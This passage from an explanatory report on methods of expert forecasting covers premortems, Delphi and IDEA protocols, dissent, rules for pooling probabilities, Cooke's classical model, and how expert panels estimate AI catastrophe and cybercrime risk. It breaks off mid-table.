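In a premortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, team members imagine that their plan has already failed, privately write down why, and then read their reasons aloud. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people who did this with a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who criticised it or listed its pros and cons. The experiment measured confidence, so it doesn't show that premortems make judgments more accurate.

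A forecasting panel also needs to do the exercise in both directions. If the organisers say only that it is 2040 and water still costs 60 cents, they give the panel a detailed story of failure, and detailed stories seem more likely than they are. Half of the panel could explain why the price was still high in 2040, and the other half why it had fallen below 20 cents by 2030. Even then, engineers who share a storyline may all think of the same few objections to it.

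### Reasons without the median

After the first round, an organiser could circulate the panel's reasons and withhold its numerical forecasts. Panellists would then have arguments to weigh but no figure to move toward. The Delphi experiments gave mixed results on whether sharing reasons improves accuracy.

*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, offers some indirect support. They analysed forecasts by 150 people on 155 questions from the American tournament. Forecasters first answered alone, then saw their group's answers and discussed them, mostly on a website that recorded who did what. People who posted more comments, and who shared and read more sources, had clearly better scores, though keen forecasters may both comment more and forecast better, whatever they read. The more active people were not noticeably more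 confident. Confidence still rose between the rounds, so the researchers suspect that seeing other people's ranges raised it. The Zurich students also grew surer after seeing one another's numbers.

Hiding the numbers makes it harder for participants to notice their own mistakes. In the reef trial, one participant entered a best estimate of 60 starfish for each two-minute survey tow and corrected it to 0.6 after the feedback. The true figure was 0.14. Organisers who circulate only reasons have to look for such mistakes themselves and ask about them privately. They also have to avoid phrases such as "most panellists think", which reveal the majority's position.

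### The IDEA protocol

The best-tested combination of these steps is the IDEA protocol, which researchers at the University of Melbourne and their colleagues refined during the tournament. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Applied to the desalination question, it would work as follows:

1. Investigate. About ten panellists clarify the question, look up what they can, and privately answer the four-step question.
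2. Discuss. The organisers convert the ranges to 80 per cent and show everyone a graph of all the answers under code names. A facilitator asks people at both ends for their evidence and settles what the words mean, such as whether the price includes piping the water to homes. Nobody has to agree.
3. Estimate. Each panellist privately answers again.
4. Aggregate. The organisers average the second answers, or weight them by each person's record on test questions.

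Unlike the traditional Delphi survey, IDEA lets panellists talk to one another and does not seek consensus. Panellists are therefore not fully anonymous during the discussion, but they give their second estimates privately, so someone who concedes a point to a senior colleague can still disregard it in their estimate.

In the tournament, most forecasters who changed their answers after discussion ended up with a better average score. In the first year, revised forecasts scored 23 per cent better than the same people's first attempts, according to Wintle and colleagues. Discussion did not seem to make group members' forecasts less independent, since the statistical dependence between them was about the same before and after it. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that the method did well compared with both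 a simple average and a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes. They note that some of their results were not statistically significant, perhaps because the study was too small.

The reef trial shows more clearly how much of the gain came from averaging and how much from discussion. Hemming and colleagues randomly divided the 76 participants into eight groups, which talked by email through a facilitator. They scored errors on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. Before the discussion, the median score was 0.042 for individuals and about 0.032 for group averages. Afterwards, the medians were 0.035 and 0.027. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate. Six of the eight groups improved, and at least that many would improve by chance about 14 per cent of the time.

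Averaging private answers therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement from 0.042 to 0.027, and discussion accounted for the rest. Discussion took up most of the effort in a five-week process, while averaging takes almost none.

Calibration also improved slightly. The typical group's 80 per cent ranges contained the true value for 9 of the 13 measurements before the discussion and 10 afterwards, even though the ranges were no wider on average. Four groups captured one more true value, and one group captured one fewer.

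Neither the tournament nor the reef trial had a control group that answered twice without discussion. RAND's students did not improve from a second look alone, but these participants had weeks to find new information. Events between the rounds would also have improved later forecasts anyway. Hanea and colleagues wrote in a 2021 review that, as far as they knew, no adequately sized experiment had compared IDEA with the other main protocols, and that nobody had measured how much depends on the facilitator.

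Organisers already use IDEA on new technologies. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* describes a panel that privately scored emerging issues, discussed them and scored them again. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adopt the protocol for estimating AI risk in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The work involved varies a lot. Participants in the tournament spent two or three hours a month, while a study of an oyster parasite (*Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*) needed a two-day workshop for 18 experts. Two international specialists had to sit out because they had helped write the test questions.

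### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

If everyone agrees at the start of a discussion, an organiser can appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. *Digital Contact Tracing Apps for COVID-19* describes seven such sessions, held while a team designed a way to evaluate the apps. In each, the members responsible for one part of the design defended it while a colleague looked for flaws and exaggerated them.

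A sincere dissenter seems to work better than someone playing the part. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that knew their dissenter was role-playing. The sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking, while the role-player tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* also concludes that natural dissent is more effective than contrived dissent.

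Dissenters also make it easier for others to disagree. When one other person in Asch's experiment gave the right answer, students went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. Errors fell to 9 per cent even when the lone dissenter was further from the truth than the majority. On a desalination panel, an expert who says 2060 may therefore make a colleague more willing to say 2046, even if 2060 is much too late. Without another dissenter, people may hide their opinions. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* cites research showing that some real jurors vote with the majority while privately preferring another verdict.

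Experiments on business decisions have generally found that a devil's advocate's critique leads to better choices than expert advice alone. However, *Conflict in intensive care units* reports that meta-analyses find only a weak link between disagreement about a task and a team's performance. None of this research tested forecasting.

Collecting first estimates privately makes real dissenters easy to find. If only one panellist answered 2060, the organiser can ask her to speak first. A devil's advocate is needed only if the first answers are all alike, and even then it may be better to recruit someone who actually disagrees. Most of the burden falls on the dissenter, since arguing against colleagues is unpleasant and may harm a career.

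### Mapping positions instead of merging them

Some versions of Delphi explore disagreement instead of seeking a single answer. Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for questions on which people's interests differ as well as their beliefs. Participants rate each option for desirability, feasibility and importance, and say how confident they are in the arguments. The organisers then circulate the strongest case for each position. In dissent-based versions, they focus later rounds on the points of greatest disagreement. Petri Tapio suggested in 2003 using cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar answers, to turn the panel's views into several scenarios.

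With the seven desalination experts, an ordinary Delphi survey would report a median of 2034. A mapping exercise might report that five experts expect cheap water between 2028 and 2038 because they think membrane costs will fall as solar panel costs did, and that the other two expect it in 2046 and 2060 because of brine disposal. A minister who read this would know to look into brine disposal, which the median alone would not suggest. But clustering methods will produce groups from almost any answers, even random ones, so the organisers should check that members of a group also share reasons.

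In practice, even policy Delphi surveys tend toward agreement. Vicente Oliva reviewed 164 studies and found that organisers used agreement thresholds ranging from 51 to 80 per cent. Vicente Oliva argues that unstated ideas about which views count as credible often tilt the results toward consensus. Only 55 of the studies described their panels in detail. Mapping also takes more work than calculating a median, since somebody has to read and sort the arguments.

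Nobody can score a map of positions the way they score a forecast, and there are no trials of accuracy. An organiser who needs a number can still take it from the private first estimates and publish the map beside it.

### The designs compared

| Design | Effect on variety | Effect on accuracy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel chosen for different knowledge | Should increase it | Probably helps; fame and experience predict little | Fair against choosing by fame, weak for variety itself |
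| Several question wordings | Increases it and exposes the effect of wording | Helps if the wordings err in opposite directions | Strong that wording matters, none on long-range accuracy |
| Private first estimates | Preserve it | Prevent cascades but may make people stubborn | Strong in conformity experiments, indirect for forecasts |
| Low, high and best values, then confidence | Unknown | Better-calibrated ranges; best estimates improve slightly at most | Fair, from small expert studies and larger online ones |
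| Reasons against one's own answer | Unknown for panels | Better calibration and sometimes better estimates | Good for individuals, weak for panels |
| Premortem | Unknown | Lowers confidence; accuracy untested | Weak |
| Reasons without the median | Probably preserve it | Mixed results | Weak |
| IDEA protocol | Mostly preserves it | Small gains from discussion, larger ones from averaging | Fair; consistent results but no control groups |
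| Assigned devil's advocate | Less than a real dissenter | Better business decisions; forecasts untested | Weak for forecasting |
| Real dissenter | Frees others to disagree | Fewer errors in conformity experiments | Strong in the laboratory, untested for forecasts |
| Policy and dissent-based Delphi | Report it instead of reducing it | Untested | None on accuracy |

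## Ways of combining judgments that disagree

An organiser who has preserved a panel's disagreement must then decide whether and how to combine the forecasts. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the other half puts it at 0.12 per cent. These were the medians of the two camps at the end of the eight-week project on AI risk. The average of the two figures is 10.1 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives 1.7 per cent, about a sixth as much.

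The two camps began at 25 and 0.10 per cent. Eight weeks of discussion lowered the average of their forecasts from 12.6 to 10.1 per cent, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, from 1.8 to 1.7 per cent. The choice between these two methods changed the combined forecast more than the discussion did.

### The average, the median and the odds

To find the geometric mean of the odds, the organiser converts each probability to odds, multiplies the *n* odds together and takes the *n*th root:

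pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The two camps' odds are 0.25 and 0.0012. Multiplying them gives 0.0003, and the square root of that is 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7 per cent. The table applies the rules to the camps and to five invented experts who put the chance of cheap desalinated water by 2035 at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80 per cent. The last row squares the pooled odds, an adjustment explained below.

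| Rule | Five experts | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 36% | 10.1% |
| Median | 30% | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 33% | 1.7% |
| The same, with the odds squared | 20% | 0.03% |

The first three rules give similar answers for the five experts, so few organisers of a panel like this need to worry about which one they use. But the rules diverge when some answers are close to zero. The median is also unstable when a panel splits into two equal camps. It lies halfway between them only by convention, and one more sceptic would lower it to 0.12 per cent, while one more worried participant would raise it to 20 per cent.

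Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives exactly the right probability. Averaging is right when one of several alternative cases holds and nobody knows which. In their example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30 per cent chance of being true if it means the English city and an 80 per cent chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If the two meanings are equally likely, the probability that the claim is true is 55 per cent. So 10.1 per cent is the right figure for a reader who thinks that one of the two camps understands the world correctly and that each is equally likely to be the one that does.

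The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if everyone is judging the same evidence and people's errors multiply or divide the odds. For the two camps, it gives odds about 14 times the sceptics' and about one-fourteenth of the other camp's. But Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, doubt that forecasters apply the same procedure to the same data and differ only through many small mistakes. That description doesn't seem to fit two camps whose odds differ by a factor of about 200.

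The geometric mean of the odds is also very sensitive to the smallest answers. If a different questionnaire had led the sceptics to answer 0.0012 per cent, a hundred times less, the average would still be 10 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall tenfold to 0.17 per cent. A single panellist who answers zero brings it to zero. This is a serious drawback for estimates of extinction risk, since the wording experiments suggest that very small probabilities are the least stable answers.

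### Extremising

Averages of any kind can be too cautious when panellists hold different evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar illustrate this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see one flip, which comes up heads, and estimate the chance that the coin is two-headed. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so each forecaster's odds double from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. If both saw the same flip, 2/3 is also the right answer for the pair. If they saw different flips, the odds double again to 4:1, and the right answer is 4/5. Both forecasts are 2/3 in either case, so nobody can tell from them alone which answer is right.

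Extremising corrects for this by pushing the pooled probability away from 50 per cent:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^*d*.

Extremising raises the pooled odds to a power *d*. A *d* of 1 changes nothing, while a *d* of 2 moves a pooled forecast of 2/3 to 4/5. If *n* people started from even odds and have entirely separate evidence, the right value of *d* is *n*. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes taking the geometric mean of the odds and then extremising as a state-of-the-art way to pool forecasts, and studies of forecasting tournaments have found that extremising improves accuracy.

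The same formula produces overconfident forecasts when people hold the same evidence. If twenty engineers each give cheap water a 2/3 chance because they have all read the same solar price data, 2/3 is still the best estimate. Treating them as independent would give odds of about a million to one in favour. Even a modest *d* of 2 would raise the estimate to 80 per cent, with no new evidence to justify it.

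The right amount of extremising therefore depends on how the organiser ran the panel. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from people who work closely together need little extremising, while those from widely different sources need a lot. After a panel has spent a week sharing its evidence, as the IDEA protocol requires, its forecasts need less extremising than its private first answers did.

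Extremising also assumes that everyone started from 50 per cent, which is seldom true for rare events. Squaring the camps' pooled odds gives 0.03 per cent, lower than even the sceptics' figure, because the worried camp's 20 per cent, being below 50, counts as evidence against a catastrophe. To correct this, Tammet and colleagues divide the product of the two camps' odds by the forecasters' shared starting odds. If both camps had started from 1 per cent, the pooled answer would be 2.9 per cent. If they had started from 0.1 per cent, it would be 23 per cent, higher than either camp's own figure, because both would have raised their estimates from the starting point. Nobody knows what probability either camp started from, or whether it was the same for both.

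On 847 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the geometric mean of the odds had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the average (lower is better). Extremising it with a *d* of 2.5 improved the Brier score by 0.001 but worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more heavily. All these methods gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.130, so for these questions weighting by recency mattered more than the choice of formula.

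### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model turns each expert's answers to the test questions into a weight. The three values that an expert gives for a question (5, 50 and 95 per cent) divide the possible answers into four bins. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 1 true value in the lowest bin, 9 in each of the middle two and 1 in the highest. The organisers compare the expert's actual shares *s* with the expected shares *p* by calculating

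2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four bins,

where *N* is the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck.

The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. For each question, it sums *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the bins, where *p* is the probability assigned to a bin and *r* is the share of the whole plausible range that the bin covers. These sums are then averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the information score and the calibration score.

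Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions. Ann usually gives wide ranges, like 2029, 2036 and 2065 on a scale from 2026 to 2076. Ben usually gives narrow ones, like 2033, 2036 and 2041.

| | True values per bin | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 88% |
| Ben | 3, 7, 6, 4 | 0.026 | 1.40 | 12% |

Ben is four times as informative as Ann, but too many true values fell outside his ranges, and her calibration score is about 32 times higher. The organisers also drop everyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, which they set at the level that gives the pooled forecast its best score on the test questions. With a cut-off of 5 per cent, Ben would get no weight.

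Organisers should then average the experts' whole probability distributions, not their percentiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90 per cent ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the value to be. In an American study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, while the median of their pooled distributions was close to the true figure of 200.

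Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, advises against pooling single-number forecasts at all. In real expert data, very large errors are so common that the average may never converge, and adding experts can make it worse. Larger and more diverse panels do help when experts give probability distributions instead.

### Weights against a plain average

In early tests, the classical model beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but the researchers had judged it by its own scoring formula, on the same questions they had used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this may have favoured the method and does not show whether it works on other questions.

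Colson and Cooke (2017) dealt with the second problem in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. For each of 33 later studies, they used 80 per cent of the test questions to set the weights and scored the result on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted forecasts beat the equally weighted ones in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the count to 42 of 49.

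The weighted forecasts' advantage came from their narrower ranges. On the questions held back, they had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but they were much more informative. Doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90 per cent range. The weighted forecasts score higher overall under Cooke's own formula, but whether narrower ranges are worth the lower calibration depends on the user. An engineer who must design for the worst case might prefer equal weights.

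Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found some support for the weights when they compared the median of each pooled distribution with the true value, a measure the formula does not reward directly. The usual shortcut, averaging the experts' middle estimates, had errors 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted forecasts and 1.46 times as large as those of equally weighted distributions. Most of the gain over the shortcut therefore comes from asking experts for ranges and pooling the resulting distributions, which needs no test questions.

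Weighting also reduces the variety of views in a forecast. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best weighted forecast had exactly the same scores as the best single expert, so it probably relied on that expert alone. That may well be the most accurate forecast, but a ministry should know when it is reading one expert's opinion.

### The trouble with test questions

Test questions must be close to the real question, and the experts must not already know the answers. Both conditions are hard to meet for new technologies. A panel on desalination can estimate what existing plants will charge next year, but accurate answers would reflect knowledge of today's contracts more than a sense of prices in 2040. Questions about how fast membranes improved in the past are closer to the real question, but a membrane engineer may remember the answers. For a device that nobody has built, the organisers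 have to borrow questions from neighbouring fields and hope that the skill carries over. The tournament on existential risks is discouraging, since participants' accuracy on short-run questions barely predicted their long-run estimates.

An expert's errors on different test questions can also be related, just as different experts' errors can. If the organisers ask for the water price in ten countries and a war then doubles the cost of energy, all ten prices will exceed expectations, and a careful expert will look incompetent because of one surprise. In simulations with related questions, Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found that up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts failed a test that only 5 per cent should fail. In three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent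 ones. Adding more questions from the same field helps only up to a point, so organisers would do better to spread them over subjects that a single event cannot affect all at once.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Another method finds well-informed minorities without test questions. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, because both sides were about equally confident. The researchers also asked everyone to predict how others would vote, and chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted.

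To see why this works, suppose that 60 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 per cent if it were. Everyone knows these two figures, starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely, and treats their own hunch as evidence. Someone whose hunch is yes then puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60 per cent, and predicts 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 per cent yes votes. Someone whose hunch is no puts the chance at 20 per cent and predicts 66 per cent yes votes. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 60 per cent vote yes, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66 = 73 per cent. Yes gets fewer votes than people predicted, so the rule picks no. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90 per cent would vote yes against an average prediction of 77 per cent, and the rule would pick yes.

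Over 490 questions, the rule made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. In one test, art professionals judged the prices of twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for each voter. The rule allowed for this and needed only about a quarter of the votes to call a work expensive. A majority vote among engineers who all know that solar prices fell would count that knowledge repeatedly in much the same way.

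It could therefore help the brine specialist on the desalination panel. She probably knows that most of her colleagues expect cheap water soon, but they may not realise that anyone disagrees.

For future events, though, the rule can only find the answer that best fits the existing evidence. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this explicit by asking whether something is more likely than not "given current evidence". If that evidence is misleading, as falling costs in another industry might be, the surprisingly popular answer will be wrong too. The rule also picks an option rather than giving a probability, and on a panel of seven, one changed vote moves an option's share by 14 percentage points. Panellists can cheat by predicting few votes for the answer they favour, although the researchers describe a payment scheme that discourages this. And when two camps have argued in public for years,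 as they have about AI, each knows roughly how large the other is, so the votes are likely to differ little from the predictions.

### One number or several

A minister who must choose a budget has good reason to want a single figure. If the organisers don't combine the judgments, each reader will pick the forecast that suits them. A single probability is also easier to score later, and it may be all that is needed to weigh costs against benefits. The usual rule is to take a precaution when it costs less than the loss multiplied by the probability of that loss.

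That rule also shows when it is dangerous to rely on a single figure. If a precaution costs 5 per cent of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking under the camps' average of 10.1 per cent but not under their geometric mean of 1.7 per cent. If it costs 1 per cent, it is worth taking under both, so the minister doesn't need to choose between them. One sceptic in the AI project thought the camps' disagreement had little practical importance for this reason, writing that a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most people dying called for the same policy response.

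A pooled figure also depends on who is invited to take part. The AI project's organisers chose camps of equal size, so the average gives each camp equal weight. With three sceptics for every worried participant, the average would have been 5.1 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds 0.45 per cent. The typical member of either camp did not believe anything close to 10 per cent.

The alternative is to report each cluster of opinion with its size, median, range and main reasons. For the AI project, an average would hide that the two camps disagree far more about when severe harm might happen than about whether it will, which a government deciding how urgently to act would want to know. Their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were close, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it fairly evenly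 over the whole period.

For dates and costs, organisers can publish the pooled distribution as well. The average of the desalination experts' distributions would have one hump around 2033 and a smaller one in the 2050s, whereas a median of 2034 with a range around it suggests that the experts broadly agree. If organisers also publish each expert's distribution under a code name, readers can combine them using a different rule or different weights, although a lone specialist on a small panel may be easy to recognise.

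If the organisers also want a headline number, they should choose the rule for combining answers before they see any, and print the result of at least one other rule beside it. Otherwise a sponsor who dislikes a result of 10 per cent can ask them to switch to another rule, such as the geometric mean, to get a different number.

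## How panels estimate AI risk

Most organisers of expert panels on AI risk ask for one headline probability, such as the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. Experts answering such a question have little to go on except its wording and any numbers they have heard before. A few organisers instead describe a chain of events that ends in harm, ask experts to estimate the probability of each step, and calculate the overall probability themselves. This gives experts more information, but the organisers have chosen most of it.

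### One headline probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey regularly produces headline figures. Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The figures for 2050 were 1 and 5 per cent, and those for 2030 were 0.08 and 1 per cent.

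These answers are more consistent than one might expect. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30 per cent of the total risk to AI. If that share is 2 percentage points, the total is about 7 per cent, which again leaves about 5 per cent for other causes. Medians need not add up like this, but the experts seem to have changed only their estimates of AI risk between the scenarios. The 0.08 per cent estimate also shows that they are willing to give figures well below 1 per cent, though they might still have answered differently if the institute had asked for odds of "1 in X".

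The fivefold difference between the two scenarios is harder to trust. Panelists who forecast both a slow and a rapid future in the same survey know which answer ought to be higher, and the medians fall on the round numbers people tend to choose (1, 2, 5 and 10). Giving each half of the panel a different scenario would show how much of the difference comes from asking about both together.

The institute also asked about a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Superforecasters made up most of the sceptical camp in the eight-week project on AI risk, so they seem to doubt extreme outcomes, not AI's ability to do serious damage.

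### Five boxes for harm

Another large panel gave much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, held in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or damage to democracy on a global scale. Assuming organisations take no extra precautions, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

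The smaller harm event in LEAP is any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 16 per cent by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a single category of risk, over a slightly shorter period and with a threshold of a million deaths.

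Some of the gap arises because the Delphi panel's definition also covered intangible harms, and because Saeri and colleagues report means while LEAP reports medians. The answer format may also have contributed. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed categories tend towards equal shares. With five levels, an equal share is 20 per cent, close to the two highest averages (21.5 and 21.0). This is a conjecture, because every expert saw the same five levels, leaving no other format to compare. Organisers could test it by giving half of a panel a version with the lower levels merged.

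The levels also leave a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. After a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, but "severe" still stopped at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up or down. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the descriptions could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line, which they use only as a reference point.

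Between rounds, the panel saw histograms of the answers along with everyone's written reasons. To save effort, the questionnaire came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, so an unchanged answer could mean that the expert stood by it or had clicked through without thinking. For severity, the researchers reported the whole distribution of answers, which avoided the common mistake of declaring a consensus once answers pass some threshold.

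### How the dates moved

Asking a panel the same question twice shows whether its opinions are changing, even if nobody can check the answers yet. In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panellists forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040, a question they had first answered nine months earlier. They used a ten-point scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

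The gap between the two groups roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both had seen the same nine months of AI news, which would bring reasonable people closer together. But the institute also publishes its results, so panellists could read one another's forecasts between waves, as in a Delphi survey. Separating the two influences would require a group that has not seen the results.

The same wave included a question about artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date for that agreement was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The question asked separately whether and when this would happen, so doubters didn't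 have to name a date they didn't believe. One format in the AI Impacts survey had that weakness.

However, the 2050 date assumes that the event happens at all. An expert who gives an 80 per cent chance that it ever happens, and an even chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives only a 40 per cent chance overall by 2050. For an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The median expert's conditional probability was 50 per cent for 2050 and 75 per cent for 2065, so the even-odds date is about 2057.

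One short-range forecast from the wave can already be checked. METR, a testing organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system could complete 80 per cent of tasks lasting an hour and a half. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four fifths of the expected increase was reported within three weeks of the survey opening.

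### Splitting the harm into steps

Risk analysts in the nuclear industry do not ask experts for the chance of a reactor accident in one go. They ask about each failure that would have to occur and combine the answers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the same idea to cybercrime. For each of nine kinds of attack, they calculate

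expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of each step, such as breaking in, gaining control of the network and encrypting the files, because the attacker has to complete them all. Experts estimate each chance assuming the previous step has worked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, that 4 per cent succeed and that each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $80 million a year. If AI raises each of the four numbers by a fifth, the harm more than doubles, to $166 million. A forecaster who gives only a single figure for total harm could easily overlook how these increases multiply.

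The human panel worked on one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on smaller firms, and the researchers used language models for the other eight. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine, whom they describe as a convenience sample. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion. The ransomware model had ten factors, and each expert estimated every factor for five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore answered 50 four-step questions, giving 200 numbers per round.

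Splitting the risk into parts shows where the experts disagree. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 1, but a government funding research would still do well to start by counting attackers. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that such a model is easier to prove wrong. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its makers can look for the faulty part. Multiplying the steps also helps protect against judging a detailed story more likely than its parts allow.

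Multiplying estimates can make a shared error worse. Suppose an expert multiplies ten estimates, each typically off by a factor of 1.3. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.3. If the expert overestimates all ten because they believe AI helps attackers with everything, the product is too high by a factor of 1.3^10, or nearly 14. A panel that shares this belief will report a total that is far too high, even though each individual answer looks reasonable.

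A model's estimate can also be too low because it includes only the harms its developers thought of. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' improvements, which would lower the total, and new kinds of attack, which would raise it. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

The workload may also have lowered the quality of the answers. Fifty estimates are far more than the twenty or so questions that make up a reasonable day's work. One expert gave a figure a third the size of the baseline, the estimate for a world without useful AI, and the researchers suspect that this expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability.

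One of the researchers' checks could introduce consensus pressure if organisers used it to weight experts. They measured whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.80, depending on the expert. The researchers regard widening the range as the rational response to disagreement, which is true if everyone has the same information, as they assume. But a specialist who knows something the others don't should be far from the average and confident, and would score badly.

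### Benchmark scores as anchors

Experts in these studies need a description of an AI system's capabilities, which the organisers usually take from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, did this in a two-hour online workshop. They chose five hacking puzzles, for which the fastest human solving times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts imagined an AI that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the chance that criminals using the AI would manage to create working malware. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25 per cent, a figure that professional forecasters had supplied.

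The experts worked in two groups. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to answer privately, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. The table gives the range of final answers in each group.

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
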